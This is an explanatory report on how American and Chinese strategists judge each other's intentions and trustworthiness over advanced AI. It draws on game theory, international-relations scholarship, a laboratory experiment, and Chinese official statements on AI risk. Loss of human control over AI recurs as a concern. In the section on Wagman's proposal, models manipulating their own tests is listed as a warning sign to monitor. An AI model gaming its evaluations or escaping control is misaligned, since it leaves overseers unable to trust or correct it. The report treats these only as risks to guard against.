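# Judging a rival's intentions and trustworthiness in American and Chinese AI strategy

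## What does it mean to judge a rival's intentions, and who disagrees about China and the United States?

In international politics, judging a rival's intentions means estimating what its leaders plan to do, or would do if they had the chance. Governments rely on these estimates when they decide whether to arm and whether to sign a treaty.

The United States and China now face this problem over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries are building systems that write software, find weaknesses in computer networks and do a growing share of the research used to develop the next systems. Some of their developers fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers and users cannot stop or correct. American strategists disagree about whether to race China to the most advanced systems, put pressure on it, or seek an agreement under which both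 sides hold back. Part of the disagreement is technical, but much of the rest is about what China's leaders want and whether they would keep their word. Chinese strategists have the same doubts about Washington.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 President Trump rejected worldwide rules on AI, while President Xi asked for joint work on safety. Xi's words are consistent with both a real fear and a hope of slowing a competitor who is ahead.

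### Capabilities, intentions and trustworthiness

Suppose an American analyst finds a very large new data centre in satellite photographs of western China. She can estimate from its size and power supply how much computing it holds, and so how large an AI model China could train there. That is a judgment about capabilities. Judging the owners' intentions means working out whether they plan to train a medical assistant or a tool for breaking into American power stations, which she cannot tell from the photographs.

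A state is trustworthy if it would keep an agreement even when breaking it would bring a short-term gain. For example, if China and the United States agreed to limit the size of the models they train, a trustworthy China would keep to the limit even if it could gain a few months by secretly exceeding it. Trust is one government's estimate of the probability that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting it, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

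It is unusually hard to infer a rival's intentions from its AI capabilities, because a data centre, unlike a nuclear missile, has many peaceful uses. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that both countries have a stake in AI that behaves as its creators intended, but that many of the dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value. A laboratory that teaches a model to find unknown flaws in software may want to repair them or exploit them, or may not have decided.

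Intentions also change. An analyst might read Xi's present wishes perfectly and still not know what he will want in five years, or what his successor will want. This creates a commitment problem, in which a state that makes a promise sincerely may later have reason to break it. When Trump met Xi in November, he said there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* pointed out, so even a Chinese official who fully believed him would have learned little about American intentions in 2030.

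### The security dilemma

Two states can fall into an arms race even if neither wants a conflict, because the steps one takes for its own safety make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Suppose, for example, that the only purpose of American limits on AI chip sales is to keep China from building better cyberweapons than the United States has. Chinese officials see a foreign power cutting off something their economy needs, so they look for substitutes. The Chinese company DeepSeek is already trying to move from foreign chips to those of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the move succeeds, Washington loses some of its leverage over Chinese AI and has a new reason to tighten the controls that still work.

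This story assumes that China and the United States are both security-seeking states, which prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of each other. An expansionist state has the opposite preference, but it would take the same observable steps. An expansionist China would also replace its foreign chips, and an expansionist America would also restrict their sale.

Two games from game theory illustrate the difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other, so each refuses to cooperate whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner settles for the rabbit. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reported that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, invoked the prisoner's dilemma when the United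 States and China declined to sign a pledge on military AI in February 2026. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), used the stag hunt, with the prevention of dangerous mistakes as part of the stag. The games differ in what the players want most, so choosing one to describe the AI competition means making a claim about intentions.

### The AI competition in December 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, American companies make the most capable AI models and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because American laboratories often use their best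 models internally for months before releasing them. The gap in computing power is larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports a smaller gap, with China at one-seventh of the American level. China's own production amounts to about 2% of the computing power of American firms this year, according to Chris McGuire in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Chinese laboratories therefore depend heavily on foreign chips that they buy, rent or smuggle.

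Some reports describe the race differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave the report's figure as 2.7%. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages compare test scores, while Epoch measures how long China takes to match a level that an American company has already reached. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the best American model scored 65 points on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of more than a quarter. Some of that gap reflects a recent change in the firm's method, which hurt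 Chinese models. The lag in months is the steadier measure, and Tom's Hardware expects it could grow to nine months.

Washington tries to preserve its lead through export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Until November, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against large rentals, which requires a licence if a seller knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department also required licences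 for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It made these changes just as Trump set out to meet Xi, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

American officials fear that if their country comes second in AI, it will face Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI, and lose world markets to Chinese firms. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials fear that the United States will keep their country permanently in second place. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that they have accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", and Hindustan Times describes a worry in Beijing that talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping America ahead.

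Sources differ on whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* relays a Chinese expert's account of hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to build models with immediate economic uses. But Hindustan Times finds Chinese laboratories as intent as American ones on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both accounts may be accurate, since a country can have hundreds of practical firms and a few very ambitious ones. Still, an analyst who looked only at the small firms would form a different idea of what China wants from one who looked only at the ambitious ones.

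### The hawks

In what follows, a hawk is someone who judges the rival likely to exploit restraint and so favours keeping or widening a lead. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argued this way on television in September 2026. His case runs roughly as follows, with the premise about intentions in italics:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. *If the United States slowed down, China would carry on and take the lead.*
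3. The United States could not check whether China was keeping a promise to slow down.
4. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

For the second premise, Sacks said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace. For the third, he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press.

The italicised premise could hold even if China is not aggressive. A government that only feared falling behind might promise to slow down and then find reasons not to. McGuire, who worked on AI and China in the Biden White House, argues for pressure largely because he doubts Beijing would keep its word.

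ChinaTalk challenges the premise on other grounds, by considering what China could do rather than what it wants to do. Chinese laboratories gain much from following close behind American ones. One way they do this is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September, American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this maliciously and on a large scale, and China's commerce ministry replied that the practice was standard in the industry, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Suppose that distillation and similar methods give China six months of progress. If American laboratories then hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories have six months' less material to learn from, and the two countries' relative positions may hardly change. Limits on the computing that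 American laboratories use would reduce their lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without any agreement, even if its rival meant to exploit the pause. The estimates are shaky because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. Still, the argument deserves an answer from hawks, because it starts from their view of China's intentions and reaches a different conclusion.

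### The doves

A dove judges the rival open to mutual restraint and so favours seeking it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took this position in September when he proposed that Trump and Xi reach a deal on AI. "This is like a one-page document," he said, as Hindustan Times reported. One can reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger both countries.
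2. *China's leaders share this fear, and would rather that both sides hold back than win a race that ends in disaster.*
3. Governments that share a fear can find terms that both would rather keep than break.
4. Therefore the United States should try to negotiate mutual restraint.

According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but he gave up nothing by saying so.

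The premise can also fail without any bad faith. China might be an unconcerned state, meaning no special harm but thinking the danger from AI is remote, and so seeing no reason to slow down. Hawks tend to overlook this because they are looking for malice. Doves have as much reason to worry about it, since a government that sees little danger will not give up much to avoid it.

Not all doves trust China, either. A columnist in Jewish World Review favours official talks but says that "trusting Beijing" is not a measure of their success. The columnist wants each side to see enough of what the other fears, and of what it is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion in check. Babic and Wong go further in Fortune, arguing that the two countries need trust to cooperate, as hunters do in a stag hunt. The New York Times' *The one danger that should unite the US and China* calls for a "trust architecture",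 an agreed system for ensuring that AI devices serve only human well-being, through which the two governments would build trust together.

A single company can hold both hawkish and dovish positions. The Associated Press observed that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both restrict access to their products in China and call the American lead a matter of national security, but also want cooperation with China on safety.

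### Restraint without trust

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the hawks' view that trust is out of reach and denies that an agreement needs it. She is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who spent years on international rules against terrorist financing. Her argument, in outline:

1. Restraint is rational for each country only if it has enough confidence that the other is restrained too.
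2. *Neither government trusts the other, but neither wants to lose control of AI, and both would comply if cheating cost more than it gained.*
3. Monitoring and penalties can make cheating easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that it does not pay.
4. Therefore the two countries can agree on restraint without trusting each other.

The central distinction is between trust, which concerns what the rival would prefer, and confidence, which Wagman uses to mean an expectation about what the rival will do. A government can have confidence in a rival even while thinking the worst of its motives, just as a shopkeeper with a camera and a locked till can expect customers not to steal without believing they are honest.

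She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development each would slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a general speed limit for AI. The signs she suggests include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The countries would slow or pause before a model had a dangerous capability, whenever progress towards it was outpacing the safeguards. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI.

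The model for the penalties is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) described how it combines shared norms with expert review and real consequences for countries that fall short. She prefers this model to nuclear arms control because nuclear programmes had identifiable facilities and tests that outsiders could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world.

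That contrast is a problem for her own third premise. If AI development is harder to locate than a nuclear programme, cheating is also harder to detect, as Sacks says. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and asks only for enough verification. It remains an open question how much would be enough and whether inspectors could achieve it.

A penalty such as losing access to foreign banks would badly hurt a small country, but it is harder to think of anything other countries could withhold from the United States or China that would outweigh a decisive lead in AI. Wagman hopes that a broad coalition such as the G20 could supply the pressure. Perhaps it could, but the size of the penalty would have to depend on how badly each government wanted to win. Whoever set it would therefore still need to estimate the rival's intentions, though less precisely than the doves must.

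## Can one state know what another intends?

Hawks, doves and Wagman all rely on some estimate of what the rival wants. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether governments can make such estimates. Realists explain world politics by the lack of any authority above states to protect them. The more pessimistic realists say that a rival's intentions are unknowable. Their critics reply that a state can reveal what it wants through the risks it is willing to take.

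### The case for pessimism

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is the best-known pessimist. He argues that no government can be certain that a powerful neighbour will never attack, or count on a higher authority for protection if it does. Because a mistake could be fatal, each state gathers as much power as it can. Its neighbours reason in the same way, so they all compete even if none of them wanted to. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that this view, offensive realism, requires each government to act as if it were certain that the others are hostile, however unlikely that may be.

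Uncertainty about a rival's intentions does not obviously justify assuming the worst. A homeowner cannot be certain that nobody will break in, but she does not spend her whole salary on locks. Mearsheimer's conclusion follows only if no evidence could make a government much less worried.

Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame defends that claim in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014). He applied his argument to the United States and China in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a Belfer Center summary for policymakers. By intentions he means a state's plans about threatening or using force in the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know those plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them, so outsiders have to infer the plans from other evidence.

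They might look at what kind of country the rival is. Rosato considers three versions of this idea:

- **Goals.** Perhaps states that seek only security are peaceful. But historians with full access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying its rivals.
- **Ideology.** Perhaps states with the same ideology trust each other. Rosato answers that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. The example depends on counting the Kaiser's Germany as liberal, which is contestable.
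- **Democracy.** Perhaps voters restrain their leaders. Rosato replies that leaders can use their authority and their access to secret information to get the policies they want.

Outsiders might instead look at what the rival does. A state could cut its forces, but Rosato says that great powers rarely do so, because it would leave them exposed. It could buy only defensive weapons, but governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. They would have even more trouble classifying an AI model that finds flaws in software. Rosato says that joining international institutions proves little, because powerful states break the rules when it suits them. Past conduct is a guide only if the leader, the domestic situation and the international situation all stay the same.

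Rosato later tested his theory on five pairs of great powers that supposedly came to trust each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900. Irfan (2023) reviews the resulting book in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* and reports that Rosato found acute mistrust in all five. Britain stopped competing with the United States because it was short of resources and had nearer enemies. If that is right, the case supports Rosato's view of trust but also shows that a great power can hold back without trusting its rival, which is what Wagman hopes for in AI.

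### The replies

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the same journal as his article. They have different reasons for thinking that states can learn about each other.

In their work on domestic character, Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened the further another state's ideology is from their own, and Owen argues that liberal states tend to trust one another and distrust illiberal ones. Even if they are right and Rosato is wrong, the United States and China would still have good reason to distrust each other, because one is a liberal democracy and the other a one-party communist state.

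Glaser concentrates on behaviour. An expansionist state gives up more than a security-seeking one when it cuts its forces or passes up an easy chance to expand, because only the expansionist state wanted to use the forces or take the territory. He also denies that assuming the worst is the cautious choice. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, while a merely insecure state presents the security dilemma. Deterring an insecure China could make it more dangerous.

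Statements may also be more informative than Rosato allows. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled a crisis in which a threatened state can do more than give in or stand firm. It can also find allies, build weapons or strike first. A government that sounds hostile risks provoking one of these responses, so it has a reason not to make threats lightly. Its statements can therefore change what a rival believes even if they are cheap talk, meaning that a false statement is no harder to make than a true one. This works better for threats than for assurances, because an expansionist state also has good reason to sound friendly.

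Rosato returned to his critics in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, and responded to six of their arguments. One is that many weak clues can add up to a reliable judgment. This seems right if the clues are independent. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is security-seeking, and then sees two friendly acts, each twice as likely from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one. Her estimate should rise to 63% if the acts are independent, but only to 46% if the second merely follows from the first. Independence is hard to establish because a government that wants to deceive will try to make all its clues point the same way.

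Observers can also use the same evidence to support opposite theories. Yoder finds in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?* that optimists take China's cooperative acts as sincere and dismiss the rest as unrepresentative, while pessimists dismiss the cooperative acts as deception.

Rosato's evidence shows that great powers can seldom be confident of each other's intentions. But to choose a policy, a government usually needs to know only whether the chance that the rival would cooperate is high enough to justify the risk, and Rosato's argument leaves open whether it can know that.

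### Promises and changing intentions

Even a government that knows exactly what its rival intends today faces the commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this problem can lead to war. If some authority could hold states to their word, Fearon observed, they could commit to using weapons only for defence. Without one, a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise about how it will act later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position.

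This could arise in AI if the United States were offered a deal in which American laboratories slowed down until Chinese ones caught up, and China promised to stop when the two were level. China's leaders might sincerely intend to keep that promise. But once level, they could carry on and take the lead, which they cannot do today, and no court could stop them. Washington might therefore refuse the deal even if it knew that Xi was sincere.

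A state's growing power also makes its present behaviour harder to interpret. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s China largely went along with American-led institutions, and American observers could not tell whether it liked those institutions or only wanted to avoid containment while its economy grew.

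Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. It has the better AI models, and if its lead grew much larger, it would have less reason to take China's wishes into account. Its behavior with a seven-month lead may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave with a five-year lead.

Changing intentions can also be a reason for hope. David Edelstein argued in 2002 that states often cooperate with a rising power while they are unsure of its intentions, partly because they hope to influence its future aims. Jeffrey Legro's *What China Will Want* (2007) criticised two popular forecasts, that power would make China aggressive and that trade would make it content. Legro thought that China's aims would depend on how its ideas about foreign policy fared as events unfolded. If so, American policy is one of the events that can shape those aims. Chip controls that convince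 Chinese leaders that Washington will never let their country prosper might help create the expansionist China that American hawks fear.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not mean to exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studied how a state can do this with costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would not imitate because it would lose too much. He found that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. His main example was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

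Yoder and Haynes present the model with simple numbers. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, which in AI might mean slowing down or continuing to race. The table gives a state's payoff in each case.

| | Both cooperate | Only the rival defects | Only this state defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking state | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expansionist state | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

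The rows differ only in whether mutual cooperation or exploiting the rival is worth 2. Two security-seeking states are therefore in a stag hunt, and two expansionist states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows which row describes its own payoffs but not which describes its rival's.

Suppose the United States is security-seeking, and let *t* be its trust in China, the probability it gives to China being security-seeking too. An expansionist China will certainly defect. A security-seeking China will cooperate if it trusts America enough, and we assume for now that it does.

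- If the United States cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 with probability 1 − *t*. The average is 3*t* − 1.
- If the United States defects, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise. The average is *t*.

Cooperation is better only if 3*t* − 1 is greater than *t*, so trust must exceed one half. The official who saw two independent friendly acts and reached 63% would cooperate, and the one who stopped at 46% would not. The threshold would be higher if a state that cooperated alone lost more than one point, as it might in AI.

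Kydd suggests that states can overcome mistrust by starting with a smaller agreement. In his model, the two states play twice, and the payoffs in the first round are multiplied by a number α. If α is 0.5, the first agreement matters half as much as the second. A good first step is one that security-seeking states will take and expansionist states will refuse, so that each side knows which type the other is before the second round.

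The calculation below uses the payoffs in the table to find how large the first step should be. It is original to this report, not taken from Kydd or from Yoder and Haynes, and it assumes that both states have the same trust *t*, below one half.

An expansionist state gives up α by cooperating in the first round, whichever kind of rival it faces. It gets α instead of 2α against a cooperator, and −α instead of 0 against a defector. In return, it appears security-seeking and can gain 2 in the second round by exploiting a trusting rival. This works only if the rival is security-seeking, which has probability *t*, so the deception is worth 2*t* on average. The expansionist state therefore won't cooperate in the first round if α is greater than 2*t*.

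A security-seeking state that cooperates in the first round gains α if the rival cooperates and loses α if the rival defects. Since defection is more likely, it loses α(1 − 2*t*) on average. But with probability *t*, it finds a partner and earns 2 from mutual cooperation in the second round. It therefore cooperates in the first round if α(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*, that is, if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

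The first step therefore tells the two kinds of state apart if α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust | Smallest first step that works | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

We can check this with trust of 0.3 and α equal to 1. A security-seeking state averages 0.5 over the two rounds if it cooperates in the first, and 0.3 if it defects. An expansionist state averages 0.2 if it cooperates and 0.6 if it defects. So a security-seeking state cooperates while an expansionist one defects, as required. The formula also matches Yoder and Haynes's predictions for trust of one third, where the range for α is 0.67 to 2. They predict that the two types will separate when α is 0.8 or 1, but not when it is 0.6, or 2, where a security-seeking state is indifferent.

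Some first step will work as long as trust is above zero, which is the core of Kydd's case against offensive realism. But the lower trust is, the harder it is to choose a step of the right size. If the step is too small, expansionist states will take it as well, and if it is too large, nobody will take it. At trust of 0.3, a diplomat who aims for the middle of the workable range can misjudge the stakes by about 43% and still succeed. At 0.1, an error of just over 11% is enough to fail.

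Kydd's optimism also depends on setting aside the possibility that two security-seeking states defect in both rounds because each expects the other to. Neither could do better by cooperating alone. Kydd thinks it unrealistic that states that trusted each other enough to cooperate would settle for this outcome, and Yoder and Haynes follow him.

### Testing the model on people

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They recruited 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. In 18 sessions, the participants played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times, which produced 8,046 observations.

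In each game a computer paired players at random and gave each one security-seeking or expansionist payoffs. In the second round a security-seeking player earned $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, while an expansionist player earned the reverse. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes of the first round were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second. After the first round players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a prize of 50 cents and said how confident they were, then played the second round.

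The results broadly matched Kydd's prediction. When the first-round stakes were low, expansionist players often cooperated too, so security-seeking players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes, security-seeking players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but many of them did not dare to cooperate. Pairs of security-seeking players did best at intermediate stakes.

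Players cooperated much less than the model predicts, though. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that two security-seeking players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%. With trust of two thirds, the rate peaked at 54%. With trust of one third, security-seeking pairs failed to cooperate between 60% and 80% of the time, even when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

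Some players were more fearful than the odds justified. Security-seeking players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time even when cooperating was the rational choice. With trust of two thirds and first-round stakes of 0.6, defectors earned 65 cents on average, while cooperators earned 91. The defectors also identified their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79% for cooperators, and seeing a partner cooperate raised their trust by less. Practice did not change how people played.

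Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition only some people have, not something anarchy forces on everyone. If this is true of governments, it matters a good deal who advises Trump and Xi.

Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials might do better than students. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share the public's common biases in judging uncertainty. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* found that leaders judging the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany sometimes ignored costly signals in favour of less costly but more vivid information, while intelligence services concentrated on weapons.

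Other differences between the laboratory and diplomacy have opposite effects. Unlike governments, the students could not talk to each other. But they knew the exact odds that their partner was security-seeking, which no government knows about a rival. The cooperation rates should not be used to predict how often Washington and Beijing would cooperate. The finding that low trust makes reassurance harder is more likely to hold, since it appeared even among people who could lose only a few cents.

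### Does AI offer first steps of the right size?

Some first steps are clearly too small. An expansionist state would give up nothing by joining a statement that humans should control AI, and little by exchanging safety tests. A permanent limit on the size of AI models is probably too large, since a government that kept to it alone might lose the race. A middle-sized step might be to let foreign inspectors count the chips in one large data centre, or to pause one dangerous kind of training for six months. These are guesses, because nobody has a good way to measure the stakes of such agreements.

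The result depends on how much the first step matters compared with the second. If Sacks is right that the leader in AI will gain a decisive advantage, almost any modest first step is tiny by comparison. An expansionist government would accept inspections at one data centre if this helped it gain that advantage later. At trust of 0.3, the first step must matter at least 60% as much as the second. Negotiators could raise this ratio by making the second step smaller, for instance by agreeing to limit training for one year rather than forever.

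The same logic is a problem for doves who want the United States to slow down alone. If ChinaTalk is right that American laboratories could hold back new models without losing much of their lead, a slowdown would be fairly safe, but it would also be weak evidence of American intentions, because an expansionist United States could take the same small risk.

Yoder describes further obstacles that apply to AI:

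- Most reassuring acts also hurt honest states. A security-seeking China that limited its AI research would be more exposed to third countries as well as to the United States, so its refusal would not prove that it was expansionist.
- Voters and other domestic audiences seldom punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival. An American president could break a promise of restraint and be praised for toughness, which makes the promise less believable in the first place.
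- States can agree on one issue and clash on another. Kydd suggested that a trade treaty could prepare the way for a security treaty, but a China that kept its word on soybeans might still cheat on AI.

Kydd's model also assumes that each state sees what the other did in the first round. A laboratory could break a pause in secret, so a first step in AI would have to be visible, such as admitting inspectors. The model also leaves out states that are unconcerned about the danger. If China thought the danger from AI was remote, it might turn down a well-chosen first step because it seemed pointless, and American officials would wrongly conclude that China was expansionist.

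One remedy Yoder suggests, which will appeal to hawks, is for a state facing a rising rival to keep up limited containment whatever the rival does. The rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so its friendly acts are better evidence of what it wants. In AI this might mean keeping some chip controls in place throughout any negotiation, although Chinese leaders who expected the controls to stay would have less reason to negotiate.

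## What have Chinese leaders said and done about AI risk?

Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI fairly often, and they spoke more plainly in 2026 than before. They tell foreign audiences that people must keep control of AI and that countries should write common rules through the United Nations. Officials writing for readers at home also mention loss of control, but as one of several worries, such as hostile propaganda, foreign spies and American technology restrictions.

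### Statements to foreign audiences

One of the earliest and most concrete statements came in July 2023, when Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments should stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Zhang and several of the other speakers below. MIRI is an American group that favours an international halt to superintelligence development. It collected these statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so its compilation is useful for finding quotations but not for judging how typical they are.

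In October 2023 China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed. The ministry supported talks at the United Nations about a new international institution to govern AI. A few weeks later China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' safety pledges.

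Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. He said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. He could have given this warning about rivalry between states without believing that AI could escape human control.

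Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 by saying that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to an Agence France-Presse report that SpaceDaily carried. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and counted a shortage of AI chips among the challenges, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation days after Trump administration unveils low-regulation strategy*.

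A year later, on 17 July 2026, Xi opened the same conference himself. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), began with the economic opportunity and then turned to risk. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Near the end he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say what these measures should be or how people might lose control.

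MIRI quotes the sentence about human control but omits the next one, about national security. Ng and Chan (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, instead emphasized that Xi had chided the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. The two sentences are compatible, because a leader can fear both that AI will escape human control and that Washington will use this danger as an excuse to keep chips from his country. Sheehan (2024) had noticed this combination two years earlier in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, which found that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained "tied up in geopolitical competition and technological advancement".

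Xi was also addressing a third audience, developing countries. He promised them 5,000 places in AI training programmes and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford University, described the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development. Calling for everyone to govern AI together helps that pitch, whatever Xi privately thinks about the risk.

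After several prominent American developers called in September 2026 for AI development to slow, reporters asked China's foreign ministry to respond. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He did not take up the suggestion of a slowdown.

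The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 was the speaker's rank. Zhang had already raised loss of control when he spoke of a stop button, and his remark was more specific than anything in Xi's speech. But Chinese officials repeat a president's phrases far more readily than an ambassador's. Two months after Xi's Shanghai speech, Chinese regulators opened their main document on AI risk with a list of phrases from the speech and promised to look for answers to four questions that Xi had asked.

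### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which English speakers usually separate. In English, a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose by mistake is a safety problem, while a spy stealing the patient's records is a security problem.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". On the cover of the regulators' *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), the translators rendered it as "safety" in the title and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The same word is the "security" in Ministry of State Security and in "political security", the Communist Party's term for the safety of its own rule.

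A foreign reader therefore has to work out from context which kind of *anquan* an official means. In 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, thought this referred to safety rather than tighter censorship of chatbots, because the phrase appeared in a passage about public security and public safety. The analyst called it the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level policy document. However, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

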